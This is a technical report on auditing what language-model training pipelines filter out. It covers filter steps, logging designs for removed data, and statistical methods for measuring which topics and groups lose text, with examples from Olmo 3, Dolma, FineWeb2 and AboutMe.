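# How to audit what AI training pipelines exclude and test models for the gaps

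## How training data is filtered, and how a filter can leave a gap

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text. Its developers collect billions of documents, most of them web pages, split them into tokens (words or pieces of words), and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. They call this long first stage pretraining. Before training, a data pipeline, which is a series of programs and human choices, discards most of the raw material, including spam, duplicates, pages in the wrong language, and text that looks badly written or dangerous. This report uses "exclusion audit" to mean a check of what such a pipeline removed or never collected, and of what the trained model cannot do as a result. The relevant work is spread across data documentation, fairness research, data-selection experiments and safety filtering, and has no agreed name.

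*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the scale of filtering. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents, and 3.15 billion of them, a little over 1%, contributed text to the pretraining data. Much of the rest was junk or copies of text that was kept, and an audit is concerned with the excluded documents that were neither.

### The steps of a pipeline

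Developers exclude data before any filter runs, when they choose where to collect it. They commonly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; the *Olmo 3* team took 104 of its snapshots, from 2013 to 2024. For academic papers, the team ran its own crawler, which did not bypass paywalls and obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers may not fetch. Licences can narrow the choice further. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), for example, presents a corpus of only public-domain and openly licensed text. Sources can also be too small. The Olmo 3 team considered a source for pretraining only if it could supply enough tokens to make a difference at that scale, and saved small, valuable sources for later training. This kind of exclusion is easy to overlook because a source that nobody collected leaves no deleted file to inspect.

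A web page arrives as HTML, which mixes the article with menus, advertising and layout code. A program called an extractor picks out the main text. This step can remove more text than any other. In the system that *ReScraper* (2026) describes, extraction removes 58% of the tokens, and deleting whole pages afterwards removes only another 6 percentage points. Extractors also differ in what they select as the main text. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors on the same pages, applied identical filters to the output, and found that 61% of the surviving pages had survived under only one extractor.

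Language identification removes pages that are not in the languages the developers want. A small classifier scores each page, and the pipeline drops those below a threshold. The threshold is a judgement call. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes an English corpus that keeps pages scoring above 0.5, while the *Olmo 3* team set the threshold at 0.65, so a page that scores 0.6 would pass the first filter and fail the second. In *Dolma* (2024), the account of an earlier open corpus, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues recommend a low threshold because language detectors are biased against the English dialects of minority groups.

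Other filters are fixed rules about the form of a text. The *Olmo 3* rules delete documents that are very short or very long, contain too few letters, or repeat themselves, and they remove lines with shopping-cart phrases. Such rules take little enough computation to run over billions of pages, and they remove a lot of machine-generated junk, but they don't take meaning into account. For example, a separate rule for PDFs removes any document that is more than 30% tables, so it would remove a statistical yearbook as well as a garbled scan.

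Many pipelines add a quality classifier, a model that scores text by its likeness to chosen "good" reference text. For *Olmo 3*, the good examples were mostly plain-language explanations and conversations with chatbots, and the bad ones came from a sample of ordinary web pages. The minutes of a parish council may be accurate and clearly written but resemble neither explanation nor chat, so they could score low. Developers use these classifiers because they save computing power. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a training run on web text ranked by an older open classifier would need about 1.35 times the computation to match one that used the company's own. But Soldaini and colleagues note that the field has no agreed meaning for "quality", and they call the selection criteria inherently ideological. Reflection AI also tested two widely used open classifiers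 on a small set of hand-picked pages, where they scored 0.65 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The company chose difficult pages, such as well-written documents on taboo subjects, so the scores are a better guide to how the classifiers handle the kind of page that matters in an audit than to how they handle the average page.

Developers use toxicity and safety filters to remove text because of its content, so that the model produces less abuse and leaks fewer private details. These filters use blocklists (lists of words that cause a document to be removed or sent for further review), lists of banned web addresses, classifiers trained on examples of abuse, and search patterns for personal data. Outsiders often cannot tell what these filters did. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and sorted the harm filters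 into eight strategies. They found no mention of a harm filter for ten of the models.

Deduplication removes exact copies first, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across pages. Training on repeated text is wasteful and encourages a model to memorise it. One copy is meant to survive, so an article that a hundred sites reprinted now counts as much as a page that nobody copied. Deduplication can also wrongly match distinct texts, and Reflection AI accepts some of these false matches in order to work at scale.

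Developers also remove text that overlaps with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions they use to test the model, because a high score means little if the model has already seen the answers. Reflection AI deletes an entire training document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test item. This rule can remove a long textbook chapter because of one exercise.

Choosing how much of each kind of page to train on also works like a filter. After cleaning, the *Olmo 3* team sorted its web pages into 24 topics, each with 20 quality tiers. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used their benchmark results to predict the best proportions. The resulting mix gave far more weight to science and software. Within each topic, the team used higher-quality pages more often. In the report's example, the top-scoring 5% of pages appear seven times and the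 bottom 40% are left out.

The counts for the Olmo 3 web pages show how many documents each step removed. The last two rows are calculated from the size of the pool before and after each step.

| Step | Documents removed (billions) |
|---|---|
| Banned web addresses | 2.3 |
| Too short or too long | 103.4 |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 56.5 |
| Internal repetition | 32.1 |
| Boilerplate and number-heavy lines | 7.1 |
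| Not English | 6.2 |
| Questionable sentences | 9.3 |
| Duplicates | 29.0 |
| Selection by topic and quality | 6.5 |

The first seven figures add up to about 3 billion more than the pool lost over those steps, and an auditor would want to know why. The figures also depend on the order of the steps. The *Olmo 3* team put the language filter near the end because it is slow, so its count of 6.2 billion leaves out every foreign-language page that a length or symbol rule had already deleted. Exact deduplication removed about 26 billion documents in the *Olmo 3* pipeline and 143.5 billion in the *CuraWeb* pipeline, which also draws on Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024 but removes copies much earlier.

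### From a removed document to a missing ability

An excluded domain is a topic, language variety, group or format that filtering removed entirely or mostly. A model has a capability gap if it performs worse in an excluded domain than it would have without the exclusion. This is hard to establish because a version of the model trained without the exclusion usually does not exist. A poor score on Welsh place names, for example, is not enough to show a gap, because the subject may be hard or the web may contain little about it.

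An audit has to check whether the filter changes the mix of data, whether the new mix changes what the model learns, and whether a test detects the difference, because any of these steps can fail.

The way text is extracted from web pages can leave a gap in what a model learns. Li and colleagues collected web pages that contain data tables and ran three extractors over them. jusText generally deletes tables, trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of cells, and resiliparse writes the cells out with spaces between them. The researchers mixed each extractor's output with ordinary training text, making it a fifth of the total, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. On a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables, the resiliparse model scored 11.9, the trafilatura model 3.7 and the jusText model 1.6. A model trained on none of these pages scored 1.1. All four scores are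 low, but the first three models had the same source pages, processed by different extractors.

The same researchers also trained models on general web text from each extractor and ran a standard suite of language tests. The scores were 42.6, 41.9 and 41.2, and the researchers think the differences are probably noise. On that suite alone, the three extractors would seem interchangeable, which is how earlier researchers had largely treated them.

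In other cases the exclusion does no significant damage, because the same knowledge may survive in other documents. A fact from a deleted forum thread may well also appear in an encyclopedia that was kept. Filters also miss some of their targets. Soldaini and colleagues note that language filtering never removes every foreign-language page. Common knowledge should be the most likely to survive in these ways. They also cite research that links how often terms appear in the training data to a model's performance on related tasks, so filtering is more likely to leave a gap in a subject that had few documents to begin with.

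Ability can also transfer from related text. The *Olmo 3* team rebalanced its program code to favour Python over Java and Markdown, and small models still improved on all but two coding benchmarks. This would make sense if practice in one programming language helps with others, but the evidence is weak because several of the usual coding benchmarks are in Python.

After pretraining, developers train on smaller and more carefully chosen collections, and a modest amount of text at this stage can have a large effect. The *Olmo 3* team took the 7,500 practice problems that accompany a mathematics benchmark, generated a hundred similar problems from each, and wrote up solutions, which came to 1.14 billion tokens. Training on these and an equal amount of web text raised the score on that benchmark by 13.2 points. If a filter had earlier removed some of the mathematics, this later training might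 hide the damage or repair it. But developers are unlikely to add examples from a domain if nobody has noticed the gap. The later Olmo 3 data concentrate on mathematics, code, question answering, reasoning and following instructions.

The remaining gaps go unseen, usually because no benchmark covers the domain. The *Olmo 3* mixture shifted weight heavily towards science and software, yet performance fell on only 13 of 54 tasks, and never by much. The topics that lost weight may have had text to spare. The result could also mean that the tasks did not test what those topics teach, since the team had chosen its benchmarks to favour science, medicine, mathematics and code. The same kind of benchmark also set the mixture's proportions, so nothing in that process protected the share of a domain without a test. The team kept four benchmarks out of development to guard against over-tuning, but each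 matches an ability that the team was already targeting.

Testing a model too early can also miss a gap. Soldaini and colleagues tested their data choices on small models straight after pretraining. They acknowledge that such tests cannot fully measure the value of program code, because models usually become able to write working programs only after further training on instructions. A developer who removed code from the training data and tested the model at that stage could easily conclude that the code did not matter.

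### Intended exclusions and collateral loss

Some gaps are intentional. Developers who remove hazardous biology from the training data want the model to know less about it, so a low score on that subject is a success. Other gaps are collateral loss, where the model loses a capability because of a filter aimed at something else.

To measure how much useful text filters can remove, Reflection AI ran the MassiveWeb filters over the technical web pages it had curated for its Beam model. Many pipelines apply this standard set of rules near the start to remove junk. The rules would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each of the mathematics, code and science collections, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. Reflection AI itself judged which pages were worth keeping. It counted only tokens, so the result doesn't show whether a model would have lost the corresponding ability.

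Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising it. This is a problem if developers want to use the same model to moderate a forum. In their own experiments, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that groups vulnerable to discrimination became even scarcer in the data after harm filtering. The 2021 audit of C4, a widely used web corpus, had already found evidence of this side effect.

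It is not always clear whether a gap is intended or collateral, partly because developers seldom write down what a filter should keep. Reflection AI removes scanned documents with too few words per page, and cites children's material with many pictures and a limited vocabulary as an example. The company aims to drop pages that teach a text model little. If the model then writes badly for five-year-olds, that could be seen as an accepted tradeoff or an oversight, and one could tell which only from the rule's stated purpose.

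An auditor also has to take into account the wishes of the people who wrote the text. Some sites use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and Soldaini and colleagues offer a form for requesting that data be removed. The *Olmo 3* team tried to infer such wishes for its PDFs from the type of document. It kept research papers that listed their authors' names and employers, because their authors meant to publish them, but removed bank statements with the same details. These exclusions can leave a real capability gap, but restoring the text is the wrong way to close it.

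An exclusion audit has to establish what the pipeline left out, including sources that nobody collected; whether each exclusion was right, given the filter's purpose and the interests of the people behind the text; and what the model cannot do as a result.

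## What to log when data is removed

Developers who want to explain removals later need a log that records each excluded item with the step, rule, score and threshold that excluded it. They have to design this log before the pipeline runs, because once a program has deleted a page and its score, an auditor can only count the loss. From totals alone, an auditor can't tell, for example, why the *Olmo 3* counts add up to more than the pool lost.

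### The fields of one record

The table gives an invented record for the minutes of a parish council, which scored too low on a quality classifier.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Document identifier | common-crawl, 2023-0933-004417 |
| Hash of the raw page | 9f2c…41e1 |
| Hash of the text that reached the filter | 07ab…c93d |
| Source and date | parish council website, crawled June 2023 |
| Pipeline version | web-english 2.3, settings file 4be1 |
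| Filter | quality classifier, version 4 (step 6 of 9) |
| Score | 0.013 |
| Threshold | remove below 0.018 |
| Part affected | whole document, 1,140 words |
| Decision | removed |
| Filters not run | steps 7 to 9 |
| Text kept | yes, in restricted storage until June 2028 |

A hash is a short string computed from a text. Identical texts always give the same hash, and different texts almost never do. If the log held only a hash of the extracted text, a new version of the extractor that changed even one character would break the link between old and new records. The hash of the raw page still matches after such a change.

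The identifier also has to carry over to new versions. *Data Format*, the document specification for the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma toolkit, calls for identifiers that stay the same from the raw data onwards. Developers can then trace any document back to its original and keep a list of documents to block, for example after a takedown request. These identifiers are unique only within a source, so the log has to store the source as well.

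A log needs to record each filter's threshold as well as its name, because some pipelines calculate thresholds from the data and the settings file may not contain the resulting values. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a web corpus in over 1,000 languages with a separate language-identification threshold for each. The threshold is the median confidence score for the language minus one standard deviation, limited to between 0.3 and 0.9. A median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would give a threshold of 0.85. With a median of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula would give 0.2, so the lower limit of 0.3 would apply. If the developers add another year of web pages, the median can change, which can change the threshold.

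A log needs to record more than whether each document was kept or removed. Soldaini and colleagues removed individual sentences from web pages for toxicity. They masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in documents with five or fewer of them, and deleted documents with more. The log therefore needs the position of each affected passage. It also needs to record reversed removals. When a language's data contained many pages in a related, larger language, Penedo and colleagues removed documents with none of the smaller language's distinctive words, but restored those whose web address contained a clue such as the language's name. An auditor who saw only the first decision would overcount the losses.

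For a duplicate, it is also useful to log the identifier of the copy that was kept, because without it nobody can check whether the two texts really matched. Penedo and colleagues saved the number of copies with each surviving document and used it to decide how often to repeat that document in training. They grouped documents by number of copies and calculated what share of each group the later filters removed. Documents from the group with the lowest removal rate appeared ten times, and those from groups above the overall rate appeared once. In French, pages with no copies were in a group above the overall rate. If the filters were wrongly removing some kind of uncopied page, their errors would also reduce the weight given to the pages of that kind that survived.

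### Four designs

Deleting the documents and keeping only counts takes the least storage. Hugging Face's *DataTrove*, an open library for processing web data, saves the number of documents each part of a job processed and removed, along with overall totals and the list of steps and settings. A new run in the same log folder overwrites these files, which could erase the only record of the run that produced the training data, so Hugging Face warns users not to reuse folders. NVIDIA's *Heuristic Filtering*, a guide to the company's NeMo Curator library, explains how to read the number of documents each stage processed. Its sample code compares only the number that entered with the number that passed all the filters, and the guide describes no way to save the removed documents.

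Counts are more useful when developers break them down. DataTrove can compile statistics for each website, and a developer who did this before and after a filter could see if the filter had removed most of a local newspaper, though not which articles. Counts for different filters also need to use the same unit. Soldaini and colleagues report that language filtering removed 61.7% of the bytes, that two sets of quality rules marked 15.2% and 22.7% of the characters, and that removing repeated web addresses cut 53.2% of the documents. A reader can't combine these figures into a single account of what happened to the corpus.

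Developers can instead write the removed documents to separate storage. DataTrove's exclusion_writer setting does this, but developers have to switch it on for each filter. Hugging Face has also published text removed from FineWeb2, and *fineweb-2* includes, for instance, a folder of removed documents in Mesopotamian Arabic. In *Clarification on data deletion rules*, a user named LeMoussel asked where to find the rule behind "duplicated_6_n_grams", a reason attached to removed French documents that refers to repeated six-word sequences. LeMoussel then worked out that the rules were in the pipeline's code and in a settings file for each language. A link to the right version of that file would have saved LeMoussel the search.

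An auditor who has the removed text can read it, try a different filter on it or restore it. But the archive contains only the text saved by the steps that removed it. Penedo and colleagues released their corpus as it stood just before quality filtering, so the release lacks the text already removed by a blocklist of adult websites, the language thresholds and deduplication.

A third design keeps the full text of a random sample. The sample should come from the documents before filtering, because an auditor needs both removed and retained pages to estimate what share of each kind of document the filters removed. A practical way to draw it is to hash each web address and include the page if the hash falls below a chosen value, which selects the same addresses every time the pipeline runs.

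A sample of one page in 10,000 from the *Olmo 3* pool would contain about 25 million documents. If they averaged 2.6 kilobytes, like the web pages in Dolma, they would take up about 66 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Estimates would be less reliable for rare subjects. A subject with a million pages in the pool would have about 100 in the sample, so an estimated removal rate of 40% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. A subject with 10,000 pages would have about one. Developers can sample small sources or languages more heavily, as long as they log the sampling rate so that an auditor can correct for it.

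The fourth design is to score every document first and filter afterwards. In the Dolma toolkit, programs called taggers write their scores to files stored alongside the text and matched to it row by row. Ai2 explains that this lets developers revise a toxicity classifier without copying the whole dataset, and try different thresholds on stored scores. A separate program then builds the training set. According to its documentation, Ai2's *Dolma Mixer*, it keeps a document that matches no "exclude" rule and, if there are any "include" rules, matches at least one of them. An auditor can reconstruct each of these decisions from the stored scores and the rules. If a recipe has only exclude rules, the auditor can rerun the program with them as include rules to get exactly the documents it left out.

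NeMo Curator also supports this design. Its Score module adds scores without removing anything, while ScoreFilter removes the documents that fail. NVIDIA recommends running Score first to see how the scores are distributed. Together Computer published precomputed quality signals with RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 30 trillion tokens. Soldaini and colleagues describe that corpus as only lightly curated, which leaves developers to choose their own filters. Outsiders can calculate what any rule based on those signals would remove, but they need each developer's rules to know what was left out of a particular model's training data.

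Scoring every page with every filter takes more computation, because slow filters process pages that a fast one would already have deleted. NVIDIA recommends running fast filters first for efficiency. The extra computation is modest for simple rules. Soldaini and colleagues measured 122 processor-hours per terabyte when they reproduced an earlier corpus's filters, and estimated that one large rented machine could process their 200 terabytes of raw files in five days. A classifier based on a large language model would need far more computation.

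| Later question | Counts only | Removed text stored | Random sample | Scores for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much did each filter remove? | Yes, in pipeline order | Yes, in pipeline order | Estimate | Yes |
| Did the pipeline remove this page? | No | Yes | Only if sampled | Yes |
| What would a looser threshold keep? | No | Yes, after running the later filters | Estimate | Yes |
| Can developers restore the text? | No | Yes | Only the sample | Yes, if they kept it |

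Keeping a short record of every removal, plus the full text and all scores for a random sample, probably suits most teams. An auditor can then check whether a given page was removed and read some of the removed text.

### Why counts depend on the order of the filters

If a pipeline removes documents at each filter, a document that would fail three filters appears in the log only under the first one it fails. DataTrove works this way because a removed document doesn't continue to the next step.

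Suppose a pipeline runs 1,000 sample pages through three filters, for length, symbols and toxicity. 600 pages pass all three. Another 100 fail only the length filter, 50 only the symbol filter and 20 only the toxicity filter. Of the rest, 150 fail on length and symbols, 30 on length and toxicity, 10 on symbols and toxicity, and 40 on all three. The same 400 pages are removed whatever order the filters run in, but the order changes how many removals the log attributes to each filter.

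| Filter | Fail this filter | Logged: length, symbols, toxicity | Logged: toxicity, symbols, length | Fail only this filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 320 | 320 | 100 | 100 |
| Symbols | 250 | 60 | 200 | 50 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

When the toxicity filter runs last, the log lists only 20 pages under it, though 100 pages fail it. A developer who sees the logged count might conclude that the filter hardly matters. An auditor checking whether it treats some groups unfairly should examine all 100 pages. The 20 logged pages are the ones that would come back if the developers switched the filter off. For the symbol filter, the logged count is 60 or 200, and neither is the number of pages that fail the filter or the number that would come back without it.

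The remedy is to run every filter on a random sample drawn before filtering, with removal turned off, and to store every result. NeMo Curator's Score module and Dolma's taggers can already do this. Two kinds of step need extra care:

- Some filters edit the text. If one deletes lines without punctuation, a later length filter receives a shorter page than the original. The sampled pages should therefore also go through the pipeline in the normal way, so that an auditor can compare the two results.
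- Deduplication depends on other documents. Two copies of a page at different addresses will almost never both land in a sample of one in 10,000, so the developers have to look up each sampled page in an index of the whole corpus.

How much the order matters varies between pipelines. Soldaini and colleagues were surprised to find that their quality, toxicity and deduplication filters removed largely different text, so their counts for these groups of filters should depend less on the order than those in the example. The small overlap also meant that the losses added up. The team tested two toxicity thresholds. The stricter one removed 29.1–34.9% of the text and generally gave better benchmark results, while the permissive one removed 5.5–7.3%. They chose the permissive one because the combined filters would otherwise have left them short of their target corpus size. A reader couldn't learn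 that reason from the threshold in a settings file or from a log of the documents it removed.

### What a filter log does not catch

A filter's log misses any text lost earlier, during extraction, and extractors differ widely in what they keep. Recording each page's length before and after extraction would at least flag the pages that lost most of their text. A pointer to the original page in the archive would let someone extract the text again.

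Pages that nobody collected leave even less of a record. Soldaini and colleagues used 25 of the 97 Common Crawl snapshots then available. They downloaded only as much as they expected to need, assuming that cleaning would shrink the text at least tenfold, and left out the rest because of cost, regardless of what it contained. A crawler that obeys robots.txt can log the address and date of each refusal without fetching the page. If a site refused Common Crawl's own crawler, a developer who downloads the archive won't find the page and may never learn why.

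Language identification errors can make a log misreport which languages were removed. Penedo and colleagues point out that if a classifier has no label for a language, the pipeline will either remove text in that language or file it under another. The classifier used for several earlier corpora has 176 labels, and the one they chose has 1,880. With the smaller set, a log could list thousands of pages in an unsupported language as poor examples of a neighbouring one.

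Developers also choose reference texts by hand, and these affect many later decisions. Penedo and colleagues used Wikipedia to calculate filter thresholds and lists of common words, and found that some Wikipedia editions contained so much English that English words got onto the lists. For many languages, the only clean text available to train the language classifier was the Bible. In the finished corpus, 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script pairs get more than half their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's narrow training data and the scarcity of online text in many languages. A log of language scores isn't enough to separate the two explanations, since a folk tale might score low because the text is noisy or because it doesn't resemble scripture.

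### Decision records

Choices like these need a separate record, written by a person at the time. The example below is for Books3, a collection of books that earlier developers had trained on and that Soldaini and colleagues left out of Dolma. The first five rows follow their paper, and the last two are suggested additions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Leave out Books3 and use public-domain books from Project Gutenberg |
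| Who decided | The Dolma team, which consulted legal and ethics experts on its data decisions |
| When | Before version 1.6 of the corpus |
| Reason | Books3 was at the centre of lawsuits over copyright, and the team meant to publish its data |
| Evidence | Press coverage of the lawsuits |
| Expected loss | Most recent fiction and non-fiction; the replacement supplies 6 billion of about 3 trillion tokens |
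| Review | When a court rules, or when licensed books become available |

"Expected loss" is the most useful entry for an audit and the easiest to leave vague. It should be specific enough to test on the trained model, such as "most recent fiction" rather than "some books". It should also include who might be affected. For the toxicity threshold, Soldaini and colleagues cite research showing that existing toxicity detection methods discriminate against minority groups. They could have recorded a prediction that text by those groups would be over-represented in the 5.5–7.3% removed.

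The person who decided to remove the data should sign the record with a name or role, so that an auditor knows whom to ask. They should also date it, which helps distinguish reasons given beforehand from those supplied after a complaint. A new record should supersede an old one without overwriting it. Listing the sources that the team rejected or couldn't obtain is also useful, since disclosure laws tend to concern the data that developers did use.

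Most decisions aren't worth this much effort. A reasonable rule is to write a decision record for each source the team rejects, each reference corpus, each blocklist and each threshold that removes more than, say, 1% of the text. Blocklists are easy to forget because they look like neutral data. Soldaini and colleagues excluded 26,123 Reddit communities, using a list they had merged from several sources. They also added any community in which more than 10% of posts were marked as unsuitable for work. A filter log would record a match with the list, but the reasons for the 10% cut-off belong in a decision record.

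### Limits on keeping removed data

Some removed material should not be archived. In many countries it is a crime to possess images of child sexual abuse, and wanting to audit a filter is no defence. A developer who finds such images has to follow the legal procedure for reporting and destroying them. The log can still record the date, the filter's version and the number of images removed, but the developer needs legal advice on whether it can include hashes. The web addresses also need protection, because people could use a list of them to find the images.

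When a filter removes a page for containing personal data, the log should record the type and number of personal details, such as "two phone numbers", but not the details themselves. A folder of every page removed for containing bank details is more dangerous than the same pages scattered across the web. European data protection law also requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose.

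Hashing a phone number does not make it safe, because there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers and a computer can hash them all in minutes to find the match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key that the developers store elsewhere, prevents this as long as the key does not leak. The result usually still counts as personal data under European law if the organisation can link it back to a person.

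If a developer removes a page on request and erases its identifier along with the text, the next crawl may collect the page again. The developer therefore has to keep some form of blocklist, and storing a keyed hash of the web address is probably the least intrusive way to do so.

An archive of the text removed by a weapons or pathogen filter would gather the most hazardous documents in the crawl in one place. For such a filter, developers can keep the scores and broad topic labels in the ordinary log and put a small sample of the text in restricted storage. An outside auditor can then submit a program for the developer to run where the data is stored, and receive only the resulting counts. Very small counts can identify a document or a person, so the developer should merge or suppress them. Text removed by the FineWeb2 filters that ran after deduplication is safer to publish than text removed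 by a hazard filter, because those FineWeb2 filters mostly target repetition and odd formatting.

Storage limits how much removed data a team can keep. In Dolma, the first stage of language filtering and deduplication reduced 175.1 terabytes to 27.7, so archiving that stage's removals alone would have taken about 147 terabytes before compression. Common Crawl keeps the original pages, so a log can often store a pointer to the page instead of a copy. The pointer stops working if Common Crawl withdraws the page, though the page's owner may have wanted the text to become unavailable.

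At 200 bytes per removed document, even the log for the *Olmo 3* web pages would take up about 50 terabytes. Most of those bytes would repeat the same pipeline version, filter name and threshold, which developers can write once per file. Recording only a 16-byte hash, a 4-byte score and a 1-byte filter code for each document would reduce the total to about 5 terabytes. An auditor with a copy of a page could still check whether the pipeline removed it and how far its score was from the threshold. The check fails if the page has changed by even one character, and nobody can recover the text from its hash to read it or score it again.

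## Measuring which topics and groups lose the most text

An auditor who has a random sample of pages drawn before filtering, and a record of what each filter did to each page, can work out whose text goes missing. The arithmetic is fairly easy. Sorting the pages into groups is harder, because web pages rarely come with details of who wrote them, and explaining a difference between groups is harder still.

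### Labelling the sample

The auditor labels each sampled page by topic, region, language variety, type of author and format (such as news article or forum thread). It is best to choose the groups before looking at any results, since some will always differ by chance.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) took their labels from "about" pages, where website owners describe themselves. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023, found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, and took one other page at random from each site. They ran the filters on that other page, so the text that triggered a filter could not also determine the label.

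The researchers used a different method for each label. Software sorted the about pages by vocabulary into 50 topic clusters, such as law or fashion. A web address containing "about-me" or "about-us" often showed whether a site belonged to an individual or an organisation, and a classifier that counted pronouns and people's names labelled the rest. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. A language model trained on 1,000 hand-labelled sentences picked out the roles that individuals claimed for themselves, such as teacher or wedding planner, and found at least one on 78% of individuals' about pages.

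The researchers labeled a site's region by the country its about page mentioned most, which gave 63% of the sites a label. Using country-specific web addresses, such as those ending in .uk, would have covered about 10%. In a hand check of 200 about pages, 79% of the sites with a detected country were based in or came from that country, and the researchers put the overall accuracy of the country labels at 91%. They did not label race or gender, because people seldom state them on these pages and a guess could easily be wrong.

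AboutMe also has no labels for dialect or format. Dialect needs its own classifier, but an auditor can often identify the format from the page's layout. A forum thread, for example, has many short posts with usernames.

### Comparing removal rates

A group's removal rate is the share of its pages in the sample that the filter removed. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a filter for captioned images in *Who's in and who's out?*, and their counts show how to compare two such rates. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image, and keeps the 30% of pairs that match best. The researchers ran it on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a public collection of web images. From a subsample of 100,000 images, they studied about 11,000 in which face-analysis software had found exactly one face. With one method of labelling gender, the filter kept 608 of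 2,444 images of women and 847 of 3,070 images of men, so the removal rates are 75.1% for women and 72.4% for men.

For a removal rate *p* in a sample of *n* pages, the usual 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This gives 73.4–76.8% for women and 70.8–74.0% for men. Although these intervals overlap, the interval for the difference of 2.7 percentage points runs from 0.4 to 5.0, which excludes zero.

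This formula is unreliable for small groups and for rates near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval works better. It also assumes the pages are independent. If a filter deletes one page of a recipe site, it will probably delete many others, so an auditor learns much less from 1,000 pages on ten sites than from 1,000 pages on 1,000 sites. Lucy and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling one page per site. An auditor with several pages per site can resample whole sites to estimate the uncertainty.

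A rate ratio divides one group's rate by another's. In the CLIP example, the ratio of the removal rates is 1.04, which looks negligible. But the ratio of the survival rates is 0.90, with an interval of 0.82 to 0.99, so an image of a woman was about 10% less likely to reach the training data. It makes sense to report both ratios. The survival ratio is more informative when a filter removes most of its input. If the filter removes very little, the removal ratio shows more clearly whom it affects, though the effect on the training data may be tiny.

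Audits usually involve many comparisons. Fifty topics and ten filters give 500, and at the usual 5% significance level about 25 of them would look significant even if topic had no effect on what the filters removed. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank ÷ number of comparisons, and flags that comparison and every one ranked before it. On average, no more than 5% of the flagged comparisons should then be false alarms.

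The CLIP difference above has a p-value of about 0.02, so it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three or more comparisons. But when Hong and colleagues labelled gender with the face-analysis software, the gap was 3.8 points across all 11,000 images, which would still be significant after correcting for hundreds of comparisons.

With very large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant. If each group has a million pages, a gap of 0.2 percentage points will usually be significant, but it is too small to justify redesigning a filter. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a ratio is worth investigating.

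### How a group's share changes

A model learns from the text that remains, so the auditor also needs to know how much of the filtered data belongs to each group:

**share after filtering = share before filtering × group's survival rate ÷ overall survival rate**

Suppose three filters run in turn. They keep 60%, 60% and 10% of the pages that reach them, but only 50%, 50% and 4% of the pages about local history. The overall survival rate is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 3.6%, and the rate for local history is 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.04 = 1.0%. If local history makes up 1% of the raw pages, it makes up 1% × 1.0 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.28%, of the pages that remain.

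The last filter cuts local history's share of the text by 60%, while each of the other two cuts it by 17%. Removal rates obscure this difference. The filters remove local history at 1.25, 1.25 and 1.07 times their overall rates. None of these ratios looks especially high, and the last filter has the lowest.

Each filter's survival rate must be measured on the pages that passed the earlier filters. Multiplying rates measured on the raw data gives the right answer only if the filters act independently. If the same local history pages tend to fail all three filters, more local history pages will survive than the calculation suggests.

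Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for filtering that makes an already scarce group scarcer. Based on the face-analysis labels, images of men outnumbered images of women by 42% before CLIP filtering and by 64% afterwards.

### What quality and language filters remove

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters that developers of well-known models had used or described. Five score pages for quality, four identify English, and one applies rules about length, repetition and symbols from DeepMind's Gopher model. Developers had used many different thresholds, so the researchers simulated two cases for the nine filters that give scores. The strict case kept only the top 10% of pages, and the lenient case removed only the bottom 10%.

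The table gives the extremes for the five quality scores.

| Reference text | Kept most often in the strict case | Removed most often in the lenient case |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia, with a classifier | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning and other services, 22% |
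| Wikipedia, with a measure of how predictable the text is | Law, 24% | Fashion, 24% |

If these filters ignored topic, every figure would be about 10%. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality classifiers act as topic filters. News and media made up 1.4% of the sites. By the share formula, the Reddit-based classifier would raise that to 1.4% × 32 ÷ 10, or 4.5%, which matches the share the researchers report. A filter's scores depend on its method as well as its reference text. Both Wikipedia-based filters used the same example of good writing, but their average scores for the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38.

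The differences also appear across occupations. The Reddit-based classifier kept 43% of pages from game developers' sites in the strict case and removed 31% of pages from home inspectors' sites in the lenient case. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations tended to get slightly lower quality scores.

The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% from law sites, most often because a page was too short. The researchers looked at some pages from the worst-affected clusters and found product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. Losing a list of dress sizes may not matter much, but photography and art sites also had high removal rates, and their captions might contain information that is scarce elsewhere.

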